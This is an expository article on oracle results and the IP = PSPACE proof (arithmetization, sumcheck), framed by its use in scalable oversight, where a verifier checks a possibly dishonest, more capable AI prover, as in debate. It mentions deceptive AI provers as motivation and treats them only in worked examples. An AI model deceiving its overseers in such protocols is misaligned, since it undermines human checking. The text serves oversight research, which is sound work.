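# Relativization and why algebraic interactive proofs fail when the judge is an oracle

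## Interactive proofs, oracles and the human judge

In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power checks a claim made by a far more powerful prover by exchanging messages with it, without having to trust it. Complexity theorists introduced interactive proofs in 1985, and since 2018 AI safety researchers have used them to model a person checking the work of a more capable AI system. However, the classical theory deals with claims that have a complete mathematical definition. Much of the work people want from an AI system has no such definition and counts as good if a careful person would judge it to be good.

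*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses contract drafting as its example. A language model writes a long contract, and its developers need to know whether the contract is right so that they can train the model on the answer. Whether a passage is right depends on how people would read it, in the worst case a judge in court. Every passage matters, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but no developer can pay experts to read a whole contract for each training example.

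Suppose the contract has 2,000 clauses and a lawyer needs five minutes for each. Reading the whole contract takes about 167 hours and yields one training label. Checking twenty clauses picked at random takes under two hours, but if only one clause is bad, the sample has a 1 percent chance of containing it. The model that wrote the contract may be able to predict which clauses a lawyer would reject. If the lawyer could question the model in the right way, twenty ratings might be as informative as two thousand, even if the model's answers are dishonest.

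Other tasks have the same structure. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and outputs one bit for each law, indicating whether the company broke it. In another of its examples, a model answers questions from a large public dataset such as the web, and lookups are the scarce resource.

### Provers, verifiers and complexity classes

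Complexity theory represents a yes-or-no problem as a set of strings L, called a language, and the claim to check is that a given string x belongs to L. For the contract, L is the set of contracts that careful readers would pass. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) restates the standard definition, in which the verifier runs in time polynomial in the length of x and may toss coins, while the prover has unlimited computing power. They exchange messages, then the verifier accepts or rejects. The exchange is a proof if it meets two conditions.

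- Completeness: if x is in L, there is an honest prover strategy with which the verifier accepts with probability 1. (Some definitions ask only for a high probability.)
- Soundness, with error δ: if x is not in L, then whatever strategy the prover follows, the verifier accepts with probability at most δ.

Completeness requires only one good prover, but soundness must hold against every possible prover, including ones nobody has thought of. This makes the definition attractive to people who worry about deceptive AI systems.

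In a classic example of what interaction adds, a prover claims that no relabelling of the points turns one network of points and lines into another. The verifier secretly picks one of the two networks, shuffles its labels, sends the result to the prover and asks which network it came from. If the claim is true, a prover with unlimited computing power can always tell. If it is false, the shuffled copy carries no information about the verifier's choice, so the prover can only guess, with a one-half chance of being right. After twenty independent rounds, a false claim survives with probability below one in a million. The verifier does very little work and does not learn how to tell the networks apart.

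Complexity classes group problems by the resources needed to decide or check them. P contains the problems that a machine can decide in time polynomial in the input length n. NP contains those where every yes answer has a certificate of polynomial length that a machine can check in polynomial time. The usual example is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a given Boolean formula, where a satisfying assignment is the certificate. coNP contains the problems where every no answer has such a certificate. One example is whether a formula has no satisfying assignment, since a single satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no.

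PSPACE contains the problems that a machine can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Its model problem, TQBF, is to decide whether a Boolean formula with alternating quantifiers ("there is an x such that for all y there is a z ...") is true. NEXP, nondeterministic exponential time, is the version of NP in which both the certificate and the time to check it may be exponential in n.

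Finally, IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof in the sense above. It includes all of NP, because the prover can send the certificate. IP equals PSPACE, by a theorem of the early 1990s whose proof rewrites formulas as polynomials.

### Oracles and relativization

An oracle machine is an ordinary machine that can also write down a string z, called the query, and receive the value O(z) in a single step, where O is a fixed function that maps each string to 0 or 1. The machine gets no information about how O(z) was determined, and O may even be a function that no program can compute. M^O denotes the machine M with oracle O, and P^O is the class of problems that polynomial-time machines can decide when they may query O.

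Fortnow, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994), calls it a misnomer to speak of giving an oracle to a class. We instead give each of the machines that define the class a way to query the oracle O. Two definitions of the same class can therefore produce different classes once the machines can query O. IP and PSPACE contain the same problems but are defined by quite different machines, so the equality IP = PSPACE does not guarantee that IP^O = PSPACE^O.

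A theorem relativizes if it stays true when every party in it has access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. For a statement of the form "C is contained in D", this means that C^O is contained in D^O for every O. For example, NP is contained in PSPACE because a machine can try all certificates one after another, reusing the same memory for each. If checking a certificate involves queries to O, the machine can make those queries too, so the argument works for every oracle. Proofs that run other machines step by step usually relativize. A proof that has to rewrite the parts of a computation fails at an oracle call, because the call has no internal steps to rewrite.

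In complexity theory, an oracle result is mostly evidence about proof methods. Fortnow explains that if a statement fails relative to some oracle, any proof of it must use a technique that does not relativize, though the statement may still be true without an oracle. In the contract problem, the computation to be checked already calls an oracle, the lawyer. A theorem that is true without an oracle but fails relative to some oracles may therefore fail for this computation.

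Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute as holding that a result on interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Taken literally, this requirement is stronger than logically necessary, because human judgment is one particular oracle, and a theorem that fails for some artificial oracle could still hold for it. But nobody can currently specify the mathematical properties of human judgment as a function, and a theorem that holds for every oracle can be applied without knowing them.

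### How long a query may be

Defining oracle access for classes bounded by memory requires choosing whether the tape on which a machine writes its queries counts towards its memory. Some of the equalities between PSPACE and proof systems depend on this choice. A polynomial-time machine only has time to write queries of polynomial length, but a machine with polynomial memory can run for exponential time, so it can write a query of exponential length if the tape does not count.

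This produces rather uninteresting differences. One example is the problem of deciding, given n, whether O returns 1 on the string of 2^n zeros. A machine whose query tape doesn't count toward its space limit can write out that string and query it using only a counter of about n bits. The verifier in an interactive proof cannot write a query that long, so it cannot check what a prover tells it about the answer. For a suitable O, the problem is therefore in PSPACE^O but not in IP^O. In *Algebrization* (2008), Aaronson and Wigderson object that this convention makes it trivial that IP = PSPACE does not relativize.

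PSPACE equals alternating polynomial time, the class of games in which two players make polynomially many moves and a polynomial-time referee decides the winner. Fortnow notes that this equality also fails relative to some oracles when queries can be exponentially long. Debate, the proof system with two competing provers, relies on this equality.

The remedy is to allow only queries whose length is polynomial in n. Aaronson and Wigderson write PSPACE^O[poly] for the resulting class; plain PSPACE^O and NEXP^O will always mean this version. The restriction changes nothing for P, NP and IP. But padding inputs with useless symbols shows that P = NP would imply the same equality for exponential time, EXP = NEXP, and this implication no longer relativizes when queries must be short. The restriction is natural for a human judge anyway, because a lawyer can rate a clause together with the definitions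 it relies on, but cannot read a question of 2^n characters.

### Human judgment as an oracle

An early paper on debate, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), replaced the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm H rather than an oracle. H takes a statement and outputs one bit, true or false. Using H to answer questions directly gives P, using it to check a proposed answer gives NP, and using it to judge a debate of polynomially many rounds gives PSPACE. The paper offered these results only as analogies. Replacing the human with H also assumes that the judge has code a protocol can break into parts, which matters for interactive proofs.

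Brown-Cohen and colleagues use an oracle instead. The machine M is a set of instructions in ordinary language, and the oracle O is human judgment, along with any other outside feedback such as search results or sensor readings. In one of their examples, a researcher wants a review of the studies on caffeine and learning. M is the plan to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, and run the statistics. Whether a given study has a clear flaw is a query to O. For the contract, M could be the instruction to ask, for each clause, whether a careful reader would accept it, and to pass the contract if every answer is yes. The claim to verify is then M^O(x) = 1, where x is the contract. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgment as a black box of this kind.

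All parties may query O, but a human rater answers only the verifier's queries. When a prover queries O, the model predicts what a rater would answer, using what it learned in pre-training or during the training itself. Training therefore needs only as many human answers as the verifier makes queries. A prover may make millions of queries using only computing time.

The model's simplifications favor everyone involved. O is a function, so it always gives the same answer to the same question, while real raters disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier answers. A fixed function also has no noise from tiredness or haste. Each query counts as one step, whether it concerns a delivery date or an indemnity clause that takes an hour to understand.

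Systematic error is harder to see in the model, because O defines what is correct. If every rater overlooks the same trap in a clause, a contract with that trap belongs to L, and even a perfectly sound protocol will accept it. Soundness protects the verifier only from contracts that O would reject. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that human judgment is fallible and that the verifier's oracle is likely to be flawed in practice, partly because developers often train a second model on a limited number of human ratings and use it in place of the raters. They also concede that they may overestimate the provers, since the theory assumes that a prover can predict human answers very accurately on any query.

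### Two separate questions

One question about a proof system is which problems it can verify at all. This is a question about complexity classes, such as whether IP^O equals PSPACE^O, and it allows the verifier any polynomial amount of work. Another question is how many oracle queries the verification requires.

A proof system can trivially handle the contract, because a verifier who puts every clause to a rater can decide the matter in polynomial time without a prover. The problem is therefore in P^O, and the remaining question is whether a prover can reduce the 2,000 queries to twenty. Suppose instead that two parties take turns amending the contract a hundred times, and the claim is that the first party has a strategy that always ends in a text the rater would accept. This is TQBF with an oracle inside the formula. The number of possible negotiations is exponential, so even a verifier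 who can request many ratings cannot check them all, and it is not obvious whether any proof system can handle the problem.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, draw a similar distinction for debate. They write that earlier work had settled what debate can decide in principle but had not analysed how much human oversight it requires. This slightly overstates the gap, since the 2023 paper with the contract example already lists the verifier's oracle queries separately from the running times of the provers and verifier. The 2026 paper also counts the bits that the judge inspects in the input and the debate transcript. For a single prover, Chen and colleagues include a limit on queries in their definition, requiring the number the verifier makes to grow more slowly than the number the computation itself makes. Membership in IP^O carries no such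 requirement. A polynomial-time verifier may make polynomially many queries, so the lawyer may still have to read all 2,000 clauses even when a problem is proved to be in IP^O.

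## 1975 to 1988: Oracle results as predictions about interactive proofs

Oracle arguments entered complexity theory through the question of whether P equals NP. Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975), in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, constructed one oracle, A, for which P^A = NP^A, and another, B, for which P^B ≠ NP^B. A relativizing proof that P equals NP would also prove that P^B = NP^B, which is false, and a relativizing proof that they differ would contradict the equality at A. So no relativizing proof can settle the question.

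### Two oracles for P and NP

A can be any PSPACE-complete problem, such as TQBF, the problem of deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. An NP^A machine guesses a certificate and checks it, querying A about certain formulas along the way. A machine with polynomial memory can do the same without the oracle by evaluating each formula itself, so NP^A is contained in PSPACE. A P^A machine can translate any instance of a PSPACE problem into a single query to A, so PSPACE is contained in P^A. Therefore P^A = NP^A, and guessing certificates gives no advantage with this oracle.

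Baker and colleagues also give a version in which the oracle A answers questions about machines that use A. It answers yes to the triple (i, x, 0^n) exactly when the i-th nondeterministic machine, using A, accepts x in fewer than n steps. The triple has at least n symbols, and a machine that stops before step n has no time to write a query that long, so each answer depends only on answers about shorter strings and A is well defined. A deterministic machine can then decide any problem in NP^A with one query.

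The separating oracle B is harder to construct. An oracle can be treated as the set of strings to which it answers 1, so adding a string changes one answer from 0 to 1. The problem that separates P^B from NP^B is whether B contains any string of length n. A nondeterministic machine guesses the string and confirms it with one query, so the problem is in NP^B. A deterministic machine has to search for the string, and Baker and colleagues build B so that every polynomial-time search fails.

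They list all polynomial-time deterministic machines and handle them one at a time. For the i-th machine, they pick a length n at which B is still empty and the machine takes fewer than 2^n steps. For a machine that runs for n^3 steps, n = 10 is enough, since it can make at most 1,000 queries and there are 1,024 strings. They then run the machine. If it answers yes, they add nothing to B, and the answer is wrong. If it answers no, they add a string of length n that it did not query. This doesn't affect the machine's run, so it still answers no, which is now wrong. For the next machine, they pick a much larger n, longer than any string queried so far.

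The same paper has a variation that is close to interactive proofs. The claim is now the opposite one, that the oracle contains no string of length n, and a nondeterministic machine is supposed to accept when this is true. If some certificate makes the machine accept a true claim, the accepting run makes only polynomially many queries, so one can add to the oracle a string of length n that the run never queries. The same certificate still makes the machine accept, although the claim is now false. For a suitable oracle C, this gives a problem in coNP^C that is not in NP^C. In terms of interactive proofs, the certificate is the prover's only message, and the machine is a verifier that tosses no coins.

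Baker and colleagues took their results as further evidence that the P versus NP question is hard. The standard way to separate two classes was diagonalization, constructing a problem that every machine in a list gets wrong. They expected any such argument to work equally well with an oracle, and so to wrongly separate P^A from NP^A. Likewise, a general method for simulating nondeterministic machines would wrongly work with oracle B. They thought studying specific, natural decision problems was more promising. Some people speculated that such questions might be impossible to settle from the axioms of set theory, though Fortnow writes that most researchers later abandoned this idea for lack of evidence.

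### The random oracle hypothesis

One could object that B is contrived, since Baker and colleagues chose each string to make a particular machine fail. Another concern is that a deterministic machine makes only polynomially many queries, while a nondeterministic machine can make exponentially many across all its possible runs. Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues recall in *Relativization* that this made it unclear whether an oracle separation reflected the power of the classes or only their machines' access to the oracle. Ronald Book, Timothy Long and Alan Selman showed that if nondeterministic machines may make only polynomially many queries across all their runs, then any oracle that separates P from NP would also prove that P ≠ NP without an oracle.

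In 1981, Charles Bennett and John Gill proposed a different remedy: choosing the oracle at random. A fair coin toss decides whether each string is in the oracle. A statement holds for almost every oracle if it holds with probability 1 over these tosses, which still allows exceptions such as the oracle A above. For virtually every statement about complexity classes, this probability is either 0 or 1, so the statement either holds for almost every oracle or fails for almost every oracle.

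A random oracle contains about half the strings of every length, so asking whether it contains any string of length n is pointless. The hard questions concern rarer patterns, such as a long block of consecutive strings that are all in the oracle. According to *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992), Bennett and Gill proved that for almost every oracle, P differs from NP, NP differs from coNP, and P equals BPP. BPP is the class of problems that polynomial-time machines that flip coins can decide with a small probability of error.

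Bennett and Gill then conjectured that relationships between complexity classes that hold for almost every oracle also hold without one. This random oracle hypothesis was attractive because a random oracle has no structure that favors one kind of machine, and because most of the results agreed with what complexity theorists already believed. Hartmanis and colleagues considered the equality of P and BPP an exception. Another reason was the intuition that a good pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output looks random, should be able to replace the oracle.

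Fortnow argues that nobody should have believed the hypothesis. A random oracle contains a great deal of information, and one can design a problem that depends on information some machines can reach and others cannot. An empty oracle contains no information, so there is no reason for the two cases to agree. This objection seems right to me in hindsight, but it was not very persuasive while the predictions kept matching expectations. Few people found the counterexamples Stuart Kurtz published in the early 1980s compelling, and the hypothesis survived until interactive proofs supplied a natural counterexample.

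### An oracle that defeats every verifier

The early protocol for telling two networks apart proves that no relabelling turns one into the other. This claim is in coNP because a single such relabelling would refute it, and nobody knew of a short certificate that proves it. The natural question was whether every problem in coNP has an interactive proof.

In *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?* (1988), Fortnow and Sipser answered the question with an oracle they had constructed in 1986. Relative to this oracle, some problem in coNP has no interactive proof. Their proof extends the argument about certificates to a verifier that tosses coins and asks follow-up questions.

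The claim is again that the oracle O contains no string of length n. Deciding whether it is true is in coNP^O because one string of length n in O refutes it. Let V be any verifier that makes at most q queries on inputs of length n, where q is polynomial in n. Completeness requires V to accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and soundness requires it to accept a false claim with probability at most 1/3.

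1. Start with an oracle that contains no string of length n, so the claim is true. If no prover can make V accept with probability 2/3, then V already fails completeness, and the oracle can stay as it is.
2. Otherwise, fix a prover P that does convince V. For each string z of length n, let Q(z) be the probability, over V's coin tosses, that V queries z while talking to P. These probabilities add up to at most q, because V makes at most q queries. There are 2^n strings, so at least one string x has Q(x) ≤ q/2^n.
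3. Add x to the oracle. The claim is now false.
4. Let P follow the same strategy as before, as if x were still missing. Whenever V's coins do not lead it to query x, V receives the same messages and the same oracle answers as before, and so makes the same decision.

The probability of acceptance can therefore fall by at most Q(x):

Pr[V accepts after the change] ≥ Pr[V accepts before the change] − Q(x) ≥ 2/3 − q/2^n.

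For large n, the right-hand side is above 1/3, so V fails soundness. Repeating the construction for every verifier, at lengths far enough apart that the changes do not interfere, produces a single oracle for which no verifier works.

We must fix P's strategy before looking for x, because V may choose its queries in response to what P tells it. After the change, P is a dishonest prover, but it needs no new strategy because it sends only what an honest prover would have sent before the change.

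With n = 20 there are 1,048,576 strings. If V makes 1,000 queries, it queries some string with probability at most 1,000/1,048,576, or about 0.00095. A verifier that always accepts the true claim will then accept the false one with probability above 0.999. Running the protocol ten times and accepting only if every run succeeds does not help much, because the combined protocol is another verifier, with 10,000 queries, and still accepts some false claim with probability above 0.99. To meet the 2/3 and 1/3 thresholds, V would have to query every string with probability at least 1/3, which takes at least 349,526 queries. At n = 40 the figure is about 367 billion.

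The same numbers apply to a version of the contract problem. Suppose a standard clause has twenty optional phrases, which gives 1,048,576 possible wordings, and a model outputs the claim that a lawyer would object to none of them. If the lawyer's verdicts can be any function of the wording, someone who can obtain only 1,000 verdicts can't check this claim reliably, even by conversing with the model. This is a worst case, since a real lawyer's verdicts on similar wordings are surely related. But to exploit those relations, a verifier needs information about the lawyer beyond the answers to its queries.

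Fortnow (1989), in *Complexity-Theoretic Aspects of Interactive Proof Systems*, gives a reversed version of the argument, in which the oracle starts with every string of length n and loses one. He also extends the argument to several provers that cannot communicate. A verifier can cross-check their answers, which makes lying harder, but the argument still works because all the provers want the verifier to accept. Once their strategies are fixed, the same counting argument finds a string that the verifier rarely queries, and no prover has a reason to mention it.

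### Why the prediction looked sound

The new oracle ruled out only relativizing proofs that IP contains coNP. Fortnow states in the thesis that relativizing techniques cannot settle whether IP contains coNP, which also requires the 1975 oracle A. Relative to A, P^A = NP^A, so coNP^A also equals P^A, and a verifier can decide every problem in coNP^A without a prover. No relativizing proof can therefore show that coNP lies outside IP.

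Fortnow and Sipser nevertheless made the stronger conjecture that some problems in coNP have no interactive proofs. Chang and colleagues write that people believed this for a while because of the oracle result.

The track record of oracle results supported using them as predictions. John Hopcroft observed in *Scientific American* in 1984 that nobody had yet solved a problem with two conflicting relativizations, and that people generally took this as a sign that the solutions were beyond current mathematics. If an interactive proof for all of coNP existed, finding it would require a kind of argument that complexity theorists rarely used.

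Other evidence did not depend on oracle results. *Does co-NP Have Short Interactive Proofs?* (Boppana, Håstad and Zachos, 1987) showed that if coNP had interactive proofs with a fixed number of rounds, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy is a sequence of classes that starts with P and NP and grows by giving NP machines oracles for the level below. Complexity theorists generally believe that it does not collapse, so coNP probably has no such proofs.

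This result does not cover protocols whose number of rounds grows with the input. There were hints that the extra rounds might matter, since William Aiello, Shafi Goldwasser and Johan Håstad had constructed an oracle relative to which protocols with a growing number of rounds can prove more than those with any fixed number. But this was also an oracle result, and it did not suggest a protocol for coNP.

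The prediction also matched intuition. A claim in coNP states that something is absent from an exponentially large set, for example that none of the 2^n assignments satisfies a formula. A verifier can try only a small fraction of the assignments, and a prover can avoid mentioning one that satisfies the formula. The oracle argument proved this intuition correct, but only when trying an item is the only way to learn about it.

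In hindsight, there were reasons for doubt. Hartmanis and colleagues point to the 1977 proof by John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant that machines can decide more problems with f(n) units of memory than in f(n) steps. This theorem fails relative to some oracles, so a nonrelativizing technique existed only two years after the paper by Baker and colleagues. The proof relies on each step of an ordinary computation involving only the few symbols next to the machine's heads, whereas the result of an oracle call depends on a whole query at once. Hardly anyone treated the theorem as a counterexample to the general rule.

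The inference from the oracle result to ordinary coNP problems had a similar weakness. In Fortnow and Sipser's argument, V can learn whether x is in the oracle only by querying x. A verifier checking whether a formula is satisfiable has the whole formula and can do more with it than try true/false assignments to its variables. The protocols that overturned the prediction from 1989 onwards depend on this access to the formula.

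## 1989 to 1992: How arithmetization proved IP = PSPACE

The conjecture that some coNP problems have no interactive proofs was disproved at the end of 1989. On 27 November, Noam Nisan e-mailed a few colleagues that he had found a proof system for the permanent, a function of a matrix that is at least as hard to compute as any problem in the polynomial hierarchy. His system used several provers who cannot communicate. Babai, in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990), recalls that trying this took considerable courage, because the oracle that Fortnow and Sipser had used against single-prover proofs also works against proofs with several provers. Nisan's method therefore could not relativize. If it worked with several provers despite this oracle, the oracle was no longer a good reason to give up on a single prover.

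Two weeks later Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow and Howard Karloff in Chicago had turned Nisan's techniques into a one-prover protocol for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including all of coNP. They and Nisan announced it on 13 December, and Babai thinks that at least a dozen people then tried to extend it to PSPACE. Adi Shamir succeeded first, and on 26 December he sent out a message with the subject "IP=PSPACE". In *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) describe their theorem as the first, to their knowledge, to hold despite a previously published oracle relative to which it is false.

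### Merging two claims into one

The permanent of an n × n matrix is a sum with one term for each way to pick one entry from every row so that no two share a column. Each term is the product of the picked entries. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and an entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to give each worker a different job they can do.

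Suppose a prover has stated the permanents of two matrices A and B, and at least one of the values is wrong, but the verifier doesn't know which. Lund and colleagues replace the two claims with one. The matrix (1 − t)A + tB equals A at t = 0 and B at t = 1, and its permanent is a polynomial in t of degree at most n. The verifier asks for the coefficients of this polynomial and checks that it gives the stated values at t = 0 and t = 1. Because at least one of those values is wrong, the prover can pass the check only by sending a wrong polynomial. The verifier then picks a random t, and the prover has to defend the polynomial's value there. Two different polynomials of degree at most n agree at no more than n points, so the prover is now almost certainly defending a false claim about one known matrix.

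Expanding the permanent of an n × n matrix along its first row writes it in terms of the permanents of n matrices one size smaller. The verifier asks the prover for these permanents, merges the n claims into one, and repeats this until the matrix has a single entry, when it can check the claim without the prover.

Lund and colleagues took inspiration from work on testing programs. Richard Lipton had observed that a program that computes permanents correctly for most matrices can be used to compute them for all matrices. His method for finding the permanent of A is to pick a random matrix B, run the program on A + B, A + 2B, ..., A + (n + 1)B, and interpolate the results back to A. Each of these matrices looks random by itself, so the program is probably right about all of them. This works only because the permanent is a polynomial, so its values at other matrices determine its value at A.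 The answers of an arbitrary oracle have no such connection to each other.

### Turning a formula into a polynomial

The permanent turned out to be unnecessary. Babai and Fortnow, and independently Shamir, applied the same idea directly to Boolean formulas by rewriting them as polynomials. This rewriting is called arithmetization. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the rules are:

- x AND y becomes xy.
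- x OR y becomes x + y − xy.
- NOT x becomes 1 − x.

The rule for OR follows from the other two, since x OR y is the same as NOT (NOT x AND NOT y), which becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). Applying the rules from the inside outwards turns any formula into a polynomial whose degree is at most the length of the formula. On zeros and ones, the polynomial has the same value as the formula.

The polynomial also has values at other numbers, and the protocol depends on those values. To keep the numbers small, all arithmetic takes place in a finite field, which consists of the numbers 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by p. In the field of 101 elements, −23 is the same as 78. Division also works, and one half is 51 because 2 × 51 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 1.

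If p is larger than 2^n, so that the count cannot wrap around, the sum of a formula's polynomial over all 2^n assignments of zeros and ones to its n variables is the number of satisfying assignments. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when this sum is 0, so the claim that none of the 2^n assignments satisfies it becomes a claim about one sum.

The verifier cannot replace the sum with a check that the polynomial is zero at a random point, because an unsatisfiable formula need not become the zero polynomial. For example, "x AND NOT x" becomes x(1 − x), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 but −20 at x = 5. The polynomial is guaranteed to match the formula only when every variable is 0 or 1, so the verifier needs a method that sums the polynomial over exactly those inputs.

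### The Schwartz-Zippel lemma

The method relies on the Schwartz-Zippel lemma. Let f be a polynomial in n variables over a field with p elements, and suppose f is not identically zero. Let d be its degree, the largest sum of exponents in any of its terms. Then f is zero at a random point with probability at most d/p.

For one variable, this is the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. For more variables, collect the terms of f by their power of x1. Let k be the highest power, and let c be its coefficient, which is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d − k in the other variables. By induction, random values for the other variables make c zero with probability at most (d − k)/p. If c is not zero, f becomes a polynomial of degree k in x1 alone, and a random x1 makes it zero with probability at most k/p. The two bounds add up to d/p.

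Applying the lemma to the difference of two distinct polynomials of degree at most d shows that they agree at a random point with probability at most d/p. If a prover sends a wrong polynomial, it therefore differs from the correct one at almost every point, and one random test will probably reveal the error.

### The sumcheck protocol

Let g be a polynomial in n variables with degree at most d in each. The prover claims that the sum of g over all assignments of zeros and ones is K. The sumcheck protocol removes one variable per round.

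1. The prover sends a polynomial s1(X) in one variable. It is supposed to be the sum of g(X, b2, ..., bn) over all zeros and ones for b2 to bn. The verifier rejects if the degree of s1 is above d or if s1(0) + s1(1) is not K.
2. The verifier picks a random field element r1 and sends it to the prover. The claim is now that the sum of g(r1, b2, ..., bn) over the remaining variables is s1(r1).
3. Each later round treats the next variable in the same way. In round i the prover sends si(X), and the verifier checks that si(0) + si(1) equals the value left over from the previous round, then picks a random ri.
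4. After n rounds no variables remain. The verifier computes g(r1, ..., rn) from the formula and accepts if the result is sn(rn).

An honest prover always passes. If K is wrong, the correct polynomial for the first round does not add up to K, so the prover has to send a different one. The two polynomials agree at no more than d points, so with probability at least 1 − d/p the random r1 leaves the prover with another false claim. The same holds in every later round. The probability that a false claim leads to a true one in any of the n rounds is therefore at most nd/p. If this never happens, the last claim is false, and the verifier detects this by evaluating g.

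A formula of length 1,000 with 100 variables can have up to 2^100 satisfying assignments, so p must exceed 2^100. The probability that the verifier accepts a wrong count is then below 10^−25. The verifier does about a hundred short checks and evaluates the formula once.

The honest prover has to add up exponentially many values. Lund and colleagues noted that this is true even for proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment, and asked whether a prover who can only decide satisfiability would be enough. The number of rounds also grows with the number of variables, which fits the earlier result of Boppana, Håstad and Zachos on proofs with a fixed number of rounds.

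### A run over the field of 101 elements

Take the formula (x1 OR x2) AND NOT x3. Three of its eight assignments satisfy it: x3 must be false, and at least one of x1 and x2 must be true. Its polynomial is

g(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 + x2 − x1x2)(1 − x3),

which has degree 1 in each variable. An honest prover claims that the sum is 3. Setting x1 = X and adding up the four cases for x2 and x3, the terms with x3 = 1 vanish. The case x2 = 0 gives X and the case x2 = 1 gives 1, so the first polynomial is X + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3 as they should.

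Suppose the verifier's random challenges are 5, 7 and 10. The table also follows a dishonest prover who claims that the sum is 4.

| Round | Challenge | Honest polynomial | Sum at 0 and 1 | Value at the challenge | Dishonest polynomial | Sum at 0 and 1 | Value at the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | X + 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 6 | 2X + 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 − 4Y | 5 + 1 = 6 | −23 = 78 | Y + 5 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 12 |
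| 3 | 10 | 78(1 − Z) | 78 + 0 = 78 | 5 | 12(1 − Z) | 12 + 0 = 12 | −108 = 94 |

Both provers pass every check during the rounds. At the end, the verifier computes g(5, 7, 10) = (5 + 7 − 35)(1 − 10) = (−23)(−9) = 207, which is 5 in this field. This matches the honest prover's last value but not the dishonest prover's, which is 94, so the verifier rejects the claim of 4.

The dishonest prover would have survived if the first challenge had been 0, the only point where 2X + 1 and X + 1 agree. Both polynomials would have given 1, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. Two different polynomials of degree 1 agree at no more than one point, so each round gives the prover at most one lucky challenge out of 101. Over three rounds, a prover claiming 4 survives with probability at most 3/101, or about 3 percent. A large enough field makes this probability as small as we like.

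The prover must send its polynomial before it learns the challenge. If it knew in advance that the first challenge would be 5, it could send 57X + 24. The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 24 + 81 = 105, which is 4 in the field, and its value at 5 is 6, the correct value for the next round. The degree must also be limited. Otherwise, the prover could send a polynomial of degree 100 that differs from X + 1 only at X = 0, where it is 2 instead of 1. Its values at 0 and 1 also add up to 4, and it is correct at 100 of the 101 possible challenges.

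### Alternating quantifiers

Sumcheck counts satisfying assignments, but the formulas in TQBF also have alternating quantifiers. Shamir turned "there exists" into a sum and "for all" into a product, both over 0 and 1. The result is a whole number that is zero if the quantified formula is false and positive if it is true.

For example, "x equals y" becomes E(x, y) = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y), which is 1 if the two bits are equal and 0 if they differ. The statement "for every x there is a y equal to x" is true. Summing E over y gives E(x, 0) + E(x, 1) = (1 − x) + x = 1, and multiplying the results for x = 0 and x = 1 gives 1. Swapping the quantifiers gives "there is a y equal to every x", which is false. The product over x is now E(0, y) × E(1, y) = (1 − y)y, and summing this over y = 0 and y = 1 gives 0.

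The protocol hardly changes. In a round for "there exists", the verifier checks the sum s(0) + s(1) as before, and in a round for "for all" it checks the product s(0) × s(1). The harder part is keeping the messages short, because products make both the numbers and the polynomials' degrees grow very fast.

Mittmann (2006), in *IP = PSPACE*, a detailed account of Shamir's proof, uses an example to show how large the numbers can get. The formula begins with a row of "for all" quantifiers and ends with "there is an x such that x OR NOT x". The innermost sum is 2, and each "for all" squares the value. With forty of them, the value is 2^(2^40), which has more than a trillion binary digits. The prover cannot send this number, but it can send a prime p and the remainder after division by p, and all later arithmetic takes place in the field with p elements. For a formula of length n, the value is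 at most 2^(2^n). A positive number that small cannot be divisible by every prime between 2^n and 2^(3n), because there are more than 2^n such primes. So if the formula is true, some prime in this range leaves a nonzero remainder. If it is false, the value is 0 and so is the remainder for every prime, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by choosing p.

The degrees are a problem because each "for all" multiplies two copies of a polynomial and can double its degree. Even the formula x1 becomes x1 to the power 2^40 when forty "for all" quantifiers over other variables are put in front of it. A general polynomial of this degree has about a trillion coefficients, too many for the prover to send or the verifier to read.

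Shamir avoided this by renaming variables. Call a formula simple if no more than one "for all" stands between the quantifier that introduces a variable and any place that uses the variable. SLMath's *Worksheet 3* (2023), which takes students through Shamir's original proof, gives this example of a formula that is not simple:

∃x1 ∀x2 ((x1 OR x2) AND ∀x3 (x1 OR x3)).

The second use of x1 comes after both ∀x2 and ∀x3. To repair it, introduce a copy of x1 right after ∀x2 and use the copy from then on:

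∃x1 ∀x2 ∃x1′ ((x1 equals x1′) AND (x1′ OR x2) AND ∀x3 (x1′ OR x3)).

The formula is still true in exactly the same cases, but now only ∀x2 comes between the introduction of x1 and its last use, and only ∀x3 between the introduction of x1′ and its last use. The arithmetic version of "x1 equals x1′" is the polynomial E from above. Mittmann shows that in a simple formula of length n, the prover's polynomials have degree at most 2n, because a product can double the degree in any variable only once. Doing this renaming for every variable and every "for all" roughly squares the formula's length, which is still polynomial.

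Alexander Shen found a simpler solution, which he published in 1992. The value of a polynomial q(x) matters only at x = 0 and x = 1, so one can replace it with

(1 − x)q(0) + xq(1),

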